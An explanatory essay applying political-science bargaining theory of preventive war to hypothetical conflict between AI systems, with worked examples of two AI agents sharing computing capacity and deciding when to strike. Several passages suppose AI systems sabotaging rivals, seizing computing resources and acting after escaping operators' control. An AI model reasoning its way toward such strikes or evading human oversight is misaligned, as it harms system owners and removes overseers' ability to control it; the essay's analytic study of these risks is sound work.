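# Accurate forecasting of power shifts and preventive war between AI systems

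## Why rational agents fight, and what preventive war means

A preventive war is an attack that one side makes now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power, and political scientists have since built a formal theory of when such fear makes fighting rational. They built it for states, but little in it depends on that. It requires two agents that have different goals and can harm each other, with nobody above them who can enforce a deal. AI systems could come to fit that description, and they might know far more about each other than governments do. If two AI systems knew each other's present strength and aims exactly, could a correct prediction of the future still make them fight?

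According to the theory, accurate forecasting of power shifts can lead to preventive war between AI systems under fairly specific conditions. The explanation begins with the more basic puzzle of why rational agents would ever fight.

### The puzzle of costly fighting

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) pointed out that however a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree to the same result beforehand and avoid the fighting. Both sides know this before the war starts. An explanation of war between rational parties must therefore show what kept them from reaching an agreement. It is not enough that each side expected to gain more than it lost, or that there was no world government to prevent the war.

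In his model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, which they can split in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and fighting costs each side 10. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any split that gives it more than 50 to war. B prefers any split that leaves it more than 30, meaning any split that gives A less than 70. The splits that give A between 50 and 70, which both sides prefer to war, are called the bargaining range. If the prize is 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the two costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

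The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs, here 20. This is also the bargaining surplus, what remains of the 100 after each side receives what it could get by fighting. The balance of power does not change the width. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, the range moves to between 70 and 90, so A gets a better deal but there is still no reason for a war. The range narrows when the costs of fighting fall relative to the stakes, which is how Fearon measures them. A conflict that does little damage, or one over an enormous prize, therefore leaves less room for agreement.

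The result needs three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the parties disagree about it. Second, neither side prefers to gamble, so each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for the whole. Third, the prize is divisible. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he doubts that this happens often, because parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

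### Two ways for bargaining to fail

If a range of acceptable deals always exists, rational parties fight only when something prevents them from reaching a deal or sticking to it. Fearon identifies two mechanisms that he thinks are important.

One reason is private information, which is what a side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not. Suppose A and B agree that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, but A does not know how much a war would harm B. If the harm is 10, B will give up as much as 70 to avoid a war. If it is only 2, B will fight over any demand above 62. A can safely ask for 62, or it can ask for 70 and risk a war, which is worth 50 to A. Asking for 70 does better on average if A thinks the harm to B is more than 60 percent likely to be 10. In that case it is rational for A to ask for 70, even though doing so will sometimes lead to war.

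B cannot solve the problem by telling A its cost, because a B with a cost of 10 would also want A to believe that the cost is 2 and offer a better split. A therefore learns nothing from the claim. This is why Fearon insists that the explanation needs both missing information and the incentive to misrepresent it. A side can make its claims more believable by doing something that a weaker or less willing side would not dare to do, such as mobilizing troops, but such actions can themselves raise the risk of war.

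Even an honest party sometimes can't reveal what it knows without losing its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan to win concessions would have spoiled it. An AI system that knows of an undisclosed flaw in a rival's software would be in much the same position, because the rival could repair the flaw once it learned of it.

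The second mechanism is the commitment problem. Both sides prefer an agreement to fighting, but one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning a war is 60 percent this year and will be 90 percent from next year on. Both would prefer a lasting 60–40 split to a war today. Next year, however, A will be able to demand 90 or more, and B will do no better by fighting than by giving in. B therefore has little reason to rely on A's promise to stay at 60, and may prefer to fight now, while it still has a 40 percent chance of taking everything. A can try to prevent this by offering B a larger share of this year's prize. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the shift, how much the two sides would lose by fighting, and how patient they are. Fearon's many-period version of the model gives the exact condition.

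In this second story, A and B correctly agree on today's odds, next year's odds and what each of them wants. Fearon argues that preventive war happens despite such agreement, and in part because of it. He is replying to the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not because it expects a later invasion, as is commonly assumed.

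If two AI systems knew each other's present strength and resolve exactly, the first mechanism would disappear. A would know whether to ask for 62 or 70, and B would accept. The commitment problem would remain, because it doesn't depend on either side lacking information.

Knowing a rival's present strength is also different from forecasting its future strength. A system might know a rival's current abilities precisely but have no idea what its next version will be able to do. Or it might know that the rival is improving quickly but be unsure how capable it is today. Knowing present strength helps the parties find a deal, but a forecast can show a declining agent that the deal will not last.

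### Prevention and preemption

Scholars of war use "preventive" and "preemptive" for different motives, though everyday speech treats the words as synonyms. Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) illustrates the difference with two Israeli strikes. The 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, because Iraq was not about to attack but was on the way to a weapon that would have changed the balance of power. The 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields was preemptive, because it answered an attack that Israel thought was close. A preemptor acts because the other side seems about to strike, or because striking first carries a large advantage. Levy's *Preventive War* adds that preemptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want one soon to avoid a worse one later.

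Some writing on AI says "preemptive" where it means "preventive", typically when discussing a strike on a rival developer or system that is merely expected to pull ahead. The two problems have different causes and remedies. Preemption is also a commitment problem in Fearon's scheme, but it comes from the advantage of surprise. Suppose A wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first and 50 percent of the time if B does, with costs of 10 each as before. A will leave B alone only if it gets at least 65 in peacetime. B will leave A alone only if it gets at least 40, which leaves at most 60 for A. No split satisfies both. In general, no self-enforcing deal exists when the gain from moving first is larger than the two sides' combined costs. This problem doesn't depend on forecasts and can arise even if the balance of power never changes. Better defences or a secure ability to strike back would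 ease it, but would not by themselves reassure an agent that expects to be overtaken.

The two motives can overlap, however. Levy observes that the less time a declining state has to take other corrective measures, the more its situation resembles preemption and the stronger its incentive to act. A state that will lose its lead over twenty years can rearm, find allies or revive its industry, but it has few of those options if it will lose its lead next month. If power among AI systems shifts quickly, the two motives could become hard to tell apart in practice.

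### What strengthens the preventive motive

Levy's 1987 article is still the usual starting point on prevention. Levy holds that a state's preventive motive grows with how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how likely it thinks it is to win a war now with bearable losses. The first three concern the future, so a better forecast will change the strength of the motive. The motive could become stronger or weaker, since the old forecast may have been too optimistic or too pessimistic.

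Sometimes two states each fear losing power to the other. In 1870, France feared a rising Prussia, while Prussia worried about the effects of French army reforms. Two sides cannot both be losing ground to each other on the same scale, and Levy attributes such mutual fears to a faulty assessment by at least one of them. Accurate forecasts would remove that cause of war. Levy allows for an exception when the two sides measure power differently, for example when one watches the global balance and the other the regional one.

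The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy instead describes prevention as a motive that contributes to wars, because he can think of no case in which it was sufficient by itself. Many declining states have let rivals rise without attacking them, as Britain did when the United States overtook it, and as the United States did when first the Soviet Union and then China built nuclear weapons. In Fearon's similar reading of 1914, fear of Russia's growth made German leaders far more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

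The record therefore supports the modest claim that an expected loss of power adds to other pressures toward war. It is a poor guide to the case of two fully transparent AI systems, because among states the preventive motive has nearly always operated alongside secrecy, bluff and domestic politics. In theory the motive could cause a war without these other factors, but there is no clear historical example of this.

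### Which side attacks

The older tradition on rising and declining powers points to a different aggressor. In *World Politics* (1958), A.F.K. Organski set out what became power-transition theory. In this theory, the international system is a hierarchy with a dominant state at the top, and war becomes most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with that state. Organski expected the challenger to start the war before it had overtaken the dominant state.

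Levy discusses a problem with this claim in his contribution to the review forum by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XII-2*, on a book about China and the United States. A challenger that attacks before it has caught up will probably lose, and it does better to wait because its odds improve each year. Organski conceded that attacking early would be foolish, and his later work with Jacek Kugler moved the attack to after the overtaking. In 2000, Ronald Tammen and colleagues restated the theory and reported newer research in which the danger rises before the overtaking and falls afterwards. It remains unsettled when these wars start and, for the same reason, who starts them.

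In the bargaining account, the declining side has a reason to hurry. The rising agent gains by delay and would prefer to avoid war until it is stronger. Levy treats attack by the challenger and preventive attack by the leader as separate routes to war during a power transition, and that distinction seems right. A rising agent might still attack early out of resentment or because it misjudges its strength, but those are different explanations for war. An accurate forecast of its own growth would give it a reason to wait.

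### What the terms mean for AI systems

In the bargaining model's sense, war between AI systems is destructive conflict between AI agents with different goals that leaves both worse off than some available agreement would. It could involve sabotage, cyberattacks or the seizure of computing resources. Competition for customers, however fierce, does not count unless the parties start destroying value to hurt each other.

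Power means the chance of winning such a conflict. Scores on tests of ability matter only so far as they change that chance, which also depends on factors such as how much hardware a system controls, its access to other networks and the people willing to act for it. Because power is relative, a system can improve quickly and still lose power if its rival improves faster. Levy argues that a state in this position may have a preventive motive even though its own strength is growing. A small shift can also matter if it carries the rival over a threshold. The standard example in Levy's work is acquiring nuclear weapons, and an AI system's first reliable means of breaking into its rival's machines might be comparable.

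Computing resources are both part of the prize and a source of power, so an AI system that secures peace by handing over computing capacity also makes its rival stronger in the next round of bargaining. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more.

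Finally, the agent may be a single AI system or many copies that act on one set of goals. Three assumptions carry over from the theory of states, and any of them could be wrong for AI systems.

The first condition is that each party acts as a unit. Copies of one model might meet it better than any government does, because they have no voters or rival ministries to satisfy. But the copies might also come into conflict with one another, or serve a company or state whose leaders make the decisions.

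Fearon's theory also assumes that the parties understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. But developers can change an AI system's goals by retraining it, and its successor may have different goals. A system that expects its rival to become friendlier has less to fear from that rival's growth. A system that expects its own successor not to share its goals may care little about the successor's power, and so have less reason to fight to preserve it.

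The most doubtful assumption is that no third party can enforce agreements between the AI systems. Today, people own the machines these systems run on, courts apply laws to those people, and an operator can usually switch the systems off. While that holds, a third party can punish a broken agreement, so the commitment problem is much less serious. The argument for preventive war applies to AI systems that have escaped such control, or to systems whose owners, like rival states, are under no common authority.

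## The argument that a declining agent with clear foresight strikes first

The commitment problem could lead to war between AI systems under no common authority, even if each knew the other's present strength and aims exactly. The rising system can try to make up for its later demands by giving the declining one more today, but there is a limit to how much it can give. If the declining system stands to lose more than that, it does better to fight while its odds are still good.

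Writers on AI took this argument from political science with little change. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict and advanced AI, its author wrote that a side that expects to lose relative power will sometimes prefer war to a settlement, even when information is complete and the stakes are divisible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the same theory to explain why AI agents might turn on each other when the stakes are high. The classic human example is Germany's fear of a rising Russia before 1914.

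*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about states, ties the danger most closely to confidence in the forecast. It examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival or coalition can constrain its holder. Adversaries are hardest to convince when they are very sure that the United States will gain the advantage and exploit it.

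The result behind all this comes from Fearon's 1995 article, and the political scientist Robert Powell later generalized it.

### Fearon's many-period model

Fearon extends the one-off bargain so that A and B divide the prize again every year, without end. Each year A, the rising agent, demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every later year. Both sides value the future less than the present. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received a year later. At δ = 0.9, a prize of 100 next year is worth 90 now, and 100 every year starting today is worth 1,000.

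A's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first year and rises to *p*<sub>2</sub> in the second, where it stays. The solution starts with the later years. Since nothing changes after the second year begins, A will from then on demand as much each year as it can without driving B to war. If the yearly prize is 1 and a war costs B a one-time amount *c*, that demand is *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*(1 − δ). It leaves B as well off as a war at that point would, with a payoff of (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ) − *c*.

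Now go back to the first year. The most A can do for B is to demand nothing and let B have the entire prize. B's best possible outcome from keeping the peace is therefore 1 + δ[(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ) − *c*]. If B fights at once, it gets (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) − *c*. Fighting is better whenever

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)².

In the earlier case, A's chance of winning is 60 percent this year and 90 percent from next year on. Suppose the yearly prize is 100, the discount factor is 0.9 and B's cost of war is 50. If B fights now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning a stream worth 1,000, so its expected payoff is 400 minus the cost of 50, or 350. If it waits, A will demand 95 a year from next year on and leave B with 5 a year, a stream worth 45 today. Even if A gives B all 100 this year, peace is worth only 145 to B, so B attacks.

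A permanent 60–40 split would be worth 400 to B, but A cannot bind itself to it. Nor would a somewhat more destructive war keep the peace. B's cost would have to reach 300, or three full years of the prize, before it settled for one good year followed by almost nothing. (With a cost that high A would take everything from the second year on, and the formula above applies only while A's later demand is less than the whole prize.)

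Patience makes war more likely here, although it helps in many theories of cooperation because patient partners have more to lose from a quarrel. If B were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.6, it would value one good year more than all the lean ones and accept the deal. An AI system with long-term goals and no expected limit on its lifespan could be very patient.

Slantchev's *Rationalist Theories of War* isolates the obstacle with a two-period model. The declining side's chance of winning is 3/4 today and 1/3 tomorrow, and each day's prize is worth 1. The rising side would give up as much as 7/6 to avoid war today. The declining side would accept that or a little less, because it too saves the cost of fighting, so there is always a payment that suits both. But the rising side has only today's prize of 1 to offer, which is too little if the combined costs of war are less than 1/6.

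A rising agent might therefore still avert war if it has savings or something else of lasting value to hand over. Fearon notes that the rising side can even gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European states that won territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this practice as one such transfer, which reduced the rivals' motive for preventive war. An AI system might similarly hand over hardware or the methods behind its improvement. Such transfers themselves change the balance of power, a complication Fearon examined in a later model.

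### Why agreement about the future does not help

Fearon claims that war can occur partly because both sides agree on the facts. To see why, suppose B wrongly believes that A's chance of winning will rise from 60 percent to only 65. B then expects to keep 30 a year, starting next year. Including the whole of this year's prize, peace looks worth 370 to B and war still looks worth 350, so B takes the deal. If someone corrected B's forecast to 90 percent, B would go to war.

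The example also shows that B fights to avoid a bad peace, not a later attack. From the second year A would demand 95 and B would give in, leaving B with 5 a year. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have great leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, but it would not have invaded the United States next. Fearon adds that one could predict higher prices without knowing anything about Saddam Hussein's future intentions, because oil generally costs more when fewer sellers compete.

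He explains 1914 in the same way. Russian leaders, fearing an attack by Germany and Austria, might have wished to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary. But such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Austria would have given way to a stronger Russia, and Russia would have pressed its advantage whether or not it wanted to conquer anyone.

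Even if B knows for certain that A, an AI system, would never start a war, B still has its reason to strike, provided that A will bargain for everything its new strength allows. B would lose that reason only if it were assured that A would be content with its old share even when it could get more. Fearon's model excludes such an A by assumption, but it is an open question whether a well-designed AI system would have to bargain for all it could get.

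B also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept A's larger demands, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to fight now. But next year B will do better by giving in, and both sides already know this. Foresight hurts B here because A can predict that B will give in, so B cannot bluff.

### Powell's general condition

The same reasoning applies beyond wars between states. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell found it in models of coups, long civil wars and politicians who shield a policy from their successors. In each case, the parties divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Either can use some form of power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the benefits, and the share each could lock in changes over time. These conditions don't require the parties to be governments,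 so two AI agents could meet them too.

Powell also argues that Fearon's exception for indivisible prizes is really a commitment problem. If A would have a 60 percent chance of winning such a prize in a war, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage. They don't because the loser might refuse to accept the result. If Powell is right, commitment problems would be the only rational cause of war between two AI systems with no secrets from each other.

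To state his condition, let *V* be the value of all the prizes from now on, and let *M*<sub>A</sub> and *M*<sub>B</sub> be what each side could get by fighting now. Let *M*′<sub>A</sub> be what A could get by fighting one period later, when it is stronger. To prevent an attack, A must offer B at least *M*<sub>B</sub>. It can give B the whole of the current prize. As for the future, B will not believe any promise that leaves A with less than *M*′<sub>A</sub>, because A could always fight for that much. The most that A can credibly offer is thus everything there is, minus today's value of *M*′<sub>A</sub>, or *V* − δ*M*′<sub>A</sub>. When *M*<sub>B</sub> is larger than this, B fights. Rearranged, the condition is

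δ*M*′<sub>A</sub> − *M*<sub>A</sub> > *V* − (*M*<sub>A</sub> + *M*<sub>B</sub>).

The left side is how much A's power grows in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

The condition becomes simpler if a war destroys a fixed share *d* of all present and future prizes. The surplus is then just the part that war would destroy. Write Δ for the rise in A's chance of winning. As the agents become very patient, with δ close to 1, the condition approaches

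Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side includes the factor (1 − *d*) because war damages the prize that A has better odds of winning. Dividing both sides by (1 − *d*) gives the threshold *d*/(1 − *d*), which rises steeply as war becomes more destructive.

| Share of the value that war destroys | Shift in A's chance of winning above which war follows |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percentage points |
| 10 percent | 11 percentage points |
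| 20 percent | 25 percentage points |
| 30 percent | 43 percentage points |
| 40 percent | 67 percentage points |
| 50 percent or more | no shift is large enough |

Peace can survive much larger declines under Powell's formula than under Fearon's. If B is very patient, Fearon's condition reduces to *p*<sub>2</sub> > *p*<sub>1</sub>, so any decline leads to war. One reason is that Fearon's war has a one-time cost, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of prizes. Permanent damage to the prize does not become negligible in this way. Which assumption suits AI systems better depends on the weapon. Wrecked data centers would be a lasting loss only if nobody rebuilt them.

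### Two AI agents sharing computing capacity

Suppose A and B are AI agents that share 100 units of computing capacity each month. A war between them would permanently destroy 20 of these units and leave the other 80 to the winner, so *d* = 0.2 and the threshold for Δ is 0.25. If they fought now, A would have a 40 percent chance of winning. Both agents have a monthly discount factor of 0.99, so the undamaged stream of capacity is worth 10,000 units today.

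If B fights now, it has a 60 percent chance of winning a damaged stream worth 8,000, so it expects 4,800. Suppose both agents know that an upgrade next month will raise A's chance of winning to 80 percent, a shift of 0.4. From then on, A could expect 64 units a month from fighting (80 percent of 80), so it could not credibly promise to leave B more than 36. Even if B received all 100 units this month, it would get at most 3,664 from peace, which is less than the 4,800 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

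If the upgrade will raise A's chance only to 50 percent, a shift of 0.1, then A could secure 40 units a month and B could get up to 60. If B also gets all 100 units this month, its total is worth up to 6,040, so it has no reason to fight.

The second result depends on which side makes the offers. In Powell's version of the model, the declining side makes them and can keep the whole surplus. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes them. If A makes the offers here, it will leave B next month with only what B could then get by fighting, which is 40 units a month instead of 60. Peace is then worth at most 4,060 to B, and even the small upgrade brings war. If B is patient enough, any shift would bring war. Powell makes a similar point in an appendix, that bargaining power partly protects a side against adverse changes. No bargain can therefore prevent war above the threshold of 0.25, and below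 it peace depends on how the two agents would share what they save by not fighting.

Powell applies the same condition to preemption. An agent that negotiates when it could attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival. With *d* = 0.2, patient agents cannot reach a peaceful settlement if striking first rather than second raises an agent's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

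Powell also describes a route to war that doesn't require a shift in power. Arming against a rival uses up resources every year, and a war might end that expense. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he thought, the country would have to consider whether to begin a war at the most favorable moment. Powell points out that Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work. In the example, if A and B each had to spend 12 units a month guarding against the other, the combined 24 would exceed the 20 that a war would destroy. At least one of them would then prefer to fight if it foresaw a long and expensive stalemate.

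### Slow shifts and long horizons

The political scientist Colin Krainin (2015) showed that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause a preventive war if they persist for long enough, though the war may come only after a delay. Powell's formula suggests that only rapid shifts are dangerous, because it compares one month with the next. Krainin presents his result as a link between the bargaining models and power-transition theory, which had always stressed long-run changes in national strength.

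A slow shift can also lead B to attack. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points a month for four months, from 40 to 80 percent, so that no single step reaches the 25-point threshold. If B looks only one month ahead, it faces the same choice as with the small upgrade, where it can hope for as much as 6,040 from peace and expects 4,800 from war. But A can wait out the four months and then secure 64 units a month, whatever it has conceded in the meantime. If B looks that far ahead, it sees that the most it could get from peace is all 100 units a month for four months and 36 a month afterward. That is worth about 3,850, which is less than the 4,800 it expects from war, so B fights now.

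For patient agents, then, the total shift matters more than the size of each step. How far ahead B can see also matters. If B looked only one month ahead, it would find peace acceptable every month, and at the end of the fourth it would hold a much weaker position than it could have fought for. B would be worse off by its own standards, but the two agents together would have kept the fifth of their capacity that a war would have destroyed. Forecasting further ahead, as distinct from forecasting more precisely, could therefore give B a reason for war even when each month's shift alone would not.

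B is likely to delay its attack when the shift in power is some way off. If A's chance of winning will stay at 40 percent for a year and then jump to 80 percent, both agents gain by sharing the undamaged capacity in the meantime, and B can wait until the last month before the jump to attack. A year without conflict would therefore be poor evidence that they had settled their differences.

### Learning more in the 1930s

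Powell uses Britain and Germany as a historical case in which knowledge brought war closer. If missing information had caused their war, Britain would have offered enough to avoid it once it knew Germany's true demands. Britain and France did spend the 1930s making larger and larger concessions, hoping to find the point at which Hitler would be satisfied. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought the annexation might be the first step in an expansion eastward but would not assume so.

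In March 1939 Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the British became increasingly sure what kind of adversary they faced. A few days before the war Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Better information had shown Britain that keeping the peace would take larger concessions than it was willing to make, so Britain did not improve its offer.

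Powell considers the objection that Germany was the side that lacked information, since Hitler may have attacked Poland in the belief that Britain would back down. Hitler called off the invasion planned for August 26 within hours of learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On August 31 he still expected Britain and France not to act. Powell concludes that uncertainty affected the timing, and that Hitler would probably not have forced a crisis over Poland that year if he had been certain of British resistance. But in the summer of 1940, Hitler attacked Britain even though it was clear that Britain would not settle. Powell admits that any view of what fully informed governments would have done is a counterfactual judgment.

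The case supports part of the argument about AI systems. Britain learned about Hitler's aims, which is different from forecasting a shift in power. Hitler did forecast such a shift. At a conference in November 1937, he said that Germany's relative military strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he was determined to secure more territory by then at the latest. A leader who expects to decline reasons this way, but the forecast set a deadline for a conquest that Hitler wanted for other reasons, so it is a weak example of war caused by foresight.

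Civil wars provide broader evidence. Powell draws on later work by Fearon, who observed that after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Ignorance of the enemy probably did not keep those wars going. A commitment problem is a natural explanation, because a rebel group that lays down its arms has little protection if the government later breaks its word.

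### What the argument needs

The conclusion that a declining AI agent will strike first depends on five premises, and foresight supplies only the last of them.

The agents must have nobody above them who can enforce a deal. With an enforcer, A could simply sign the permanent 60–40 split.

The shift must also be large compared with the damage a war would do, and A must be unable to offset it. Both Fearon and Powell, in his treatment of preventive war, take the shift as given. If A has to choose to grow, B may be able to deter it in advance. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains this for the case where military investments are fully observable.

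A third premise is that a strike works. In the models a war is final, and the loser never bargains again. An AI agent with copies on many networks might survive an attack and resume its growth a few months later. B would then have gained only a delay, which is worth far less than the permanent share that makes war attractive in the examples. B might still attack for a different reason, which is that the delay would give it time to catch up.

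The argument also requires that war destroy little enough of what the two sides are fighting over. This premise could hold more easily for AI systems than for states, because an attack that disabled a rival's software but left its hardware running might destroy very little. At *d* = 0.05, a shift in power of about 5 percentage points is enough to rule out a peaceful bargain. A conflict that spread to power grids and chip factories would destroy more. The table's last row implies that if patient agents expected war to destroy half of everything at stake, no shift in power could rule out a peaceful bargain between them.

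The final premise is that B believes the forecast. An accurate forecast changes B's beliefs about a shift that was coming anyway, without making A grow faster or B's weapons more effective. If the shift is small, the forecast should reassure B. Foresight on A's side may even help, since A will not think to offer B compensation if it fails to notice how threatening its growth looks. The danger arises when the shift is large, B would otherwise have missed or underrated it, and the forecast is convincing enough to act on. If the forecast is uncertain, B must also weigh the chance of starting a war over a shift that never comes.

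## The argument that visible power shifts are deterred or settled in advance

In the examples so far, B sees A's upgrade coming and can only fight or decline. But somebody often decides whether an upgrade happens. If A makes that decision and knows that B would attack in response, it may decide against the upgrade, in which case accurate forecasting would prevent war.

Political scientists call a power shift exogenous if it happens whatever the two sides do, as in Fearon's and Powell's models, and endogenous if one side brings it about by investing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts are endogenous because they come from military investment rather than economic growth. Political Violence at a Glance gives some examples. In the 1980s the Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but the resulting shift was mild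 and gradual, neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never saw them as security threats. Iran's economy was not catching up with America's, yet building nuclear weapons would have made Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

### Why nobody makes a large investment in plain sight

Debs and Monteiro's basic model has two rounds. In the first, A decides whether to invest in becoming stronger in the second. B then gets a signal that may fail to reveal an investment but never shows one that A hasn't made. B can strike, which keeps A at its old strength, or offer A a share of the prize. In the second round, any investment that B hasn't stopped makes A stronger, and the two sides divide the prize again.

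Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each round, and both rounds count equally. A war in the first round would give A 30 and B 50 and destroy the other 20. If A invests, it loses 10 but could get 70 instead of 30 by fighting in the second round. B makes the offers, so it gives A only as much as A could get by fighting.

The solution starts from the second round, where B must give A 70 if A has grown and 30 if it hasn't. If B learns in the first round that A has invested, keeping the peace would give B 70 now and 30 later, or 100 in all. Striking would give it 50 now and, because A would still be weak, 70 later, or 120 in all, so B strikes. A can work this out before it invests. If it invests and B strikes, A gets 30 in each round, or 60, minus the one-time cost of 10, which leaves 50. If it doesn't invest, it gets 60. A therefore doesn't invest, and B, expecting this, prefers a peace worth 140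 to a war worth 120.

A smaller investment also leads to peace, because B prefers to allow it. If it raised A's later share only from 30 to 45, B would lose 15 by allowing it and 20 by fighting. When B can see everything, then, no shift leads to war, because B allows small ones and A never attempts large ones. A version of Powell's condition, which compares the shift with the damage of war, still applies in this model, but here it determines whether B's threat to fight is believable.

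### Secret investment and mistaken strikes

B doesn't need perfect information to deter A. If B detects an investment with probability *p*, A can expect to gain 40(1 − *p*) by investing, at a cost of 10. It is not worth A's while if *p* is at least 75 percent. In general, if Δ is the rise in what A could get by fighting, *k* is the cost of the investment and δ is the discount factor, A holds back when

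(1 − *p*)δΔ ≤ *k*.

Below that level of detection, neither side has one best strategy. If A never invested, B would never strike without evidence, so A could then invest and probably get away with it. If A always invested, B would always strike and A would waste its money. In the solution, both sides are unpredictable. A invests just often enough that B, when it sees nothing, is unsure whether to strike, and B strikes without evidence just often enough that A gains nothing on average by investing.

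| Chance that B detects an investment | Chance that A invests | Chance that B strikes when it sees nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars in which A had not invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| 25 percent | 57 percent | 67 percent | 71 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 50 percent | 67 percent | 25 percent |
| 70 percent | 77 percent | 17 percent | 62 percent | 6 percent |
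| 75 percent or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | no wars |

The last column counts mistaken wars, which happen because an A that has done nothing looks the same as an A that has hidden its investment well. In their appendix, Debs and Monteiro prove that a better signal always makes war less likely and a smaller share of wars mistaken. In this example, though, the chance of war falls only from 75 to about 60 percent as detection approaches the threshold, and then drops to zero. A also invests more often as detection improves, because B attacks less often without evidence. The sudden drop depends on A knowing exactly how good B's detection is. Real rivals wouldn't know this, so in practice the chance of war would probably fall more gradually.

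When strikes are more effective, more of them are also mistaken. In a longer version of the model, a strike prevents A from investing for a number of rounds, and a more effective strike does so for longer. If a strike would stop A for many rounds, even a slight suspicion is enough to justify it. A responds by investing less often. But B must keep striking at the same rate when it has no evidence, because the risk of such a strike is what makes investing not worthwhile for A. More of B's strikes therefore hit an A that has not invested.

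Suppose an investment costs A 20 and permanently raises what A can claim by 10 a round, a war destroys 20, the discount factor is 0.9, and B detects half of all investments. If a strike sets A back by only one round, striking isn't worthwhile and B lets A grow. If it sets A back by three rounds, the chance of war in each round in which A could invest is about 62 percent, and two-thirds of the wars are mistaken. With a twenty-round setback, the chance is 57 percent, but more than nine in ten wars are mistaken.

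### The invasion of Iraq

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) uses the model to explain the American invasion of 2003. The United States suspected that Iraq was trying to build nuclear weapons, which would have shifted power greatly and rapidly, and it expected fairly low losses in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq. After the September 11 attacks, American leaders had less confidence that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq, but their findings were ambiguous, and it became clear only after the invasion that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. North Korea had a nuclear program, but it could have done great damage with conventional weapons, so a strike there would have led to much greater losses.

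The political scientist David Lake objected that the Bush administration was not uncertain, because everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not sure Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or count on catching a later attempt. Lake also pointed out that Saddam Hussein deliberately kept his weapons programs ambiguous, in part to deter Iran and potential rebels at home. This second objection seems to weaken the hope that visibility brings peace more than the first does. The model has only two sides, so an A that isn't investing has every reason to let B see that. An AI system with several rivals, however, might want some of them to overestimate it.

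### Settling a shift as it happens

Foresight might also keep the peace when nobody prevents the shift. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow argue that rational states press for a better deal whenever they expect to get one. If both sides anticipate the shift, the declining side grants these demands as its rival rises, so grievances cannot build up into a major war. Kim and Morrow were criticizing power-transition theory, which relies heavily on a challenger's accumulated dissatisfaction to explain war.

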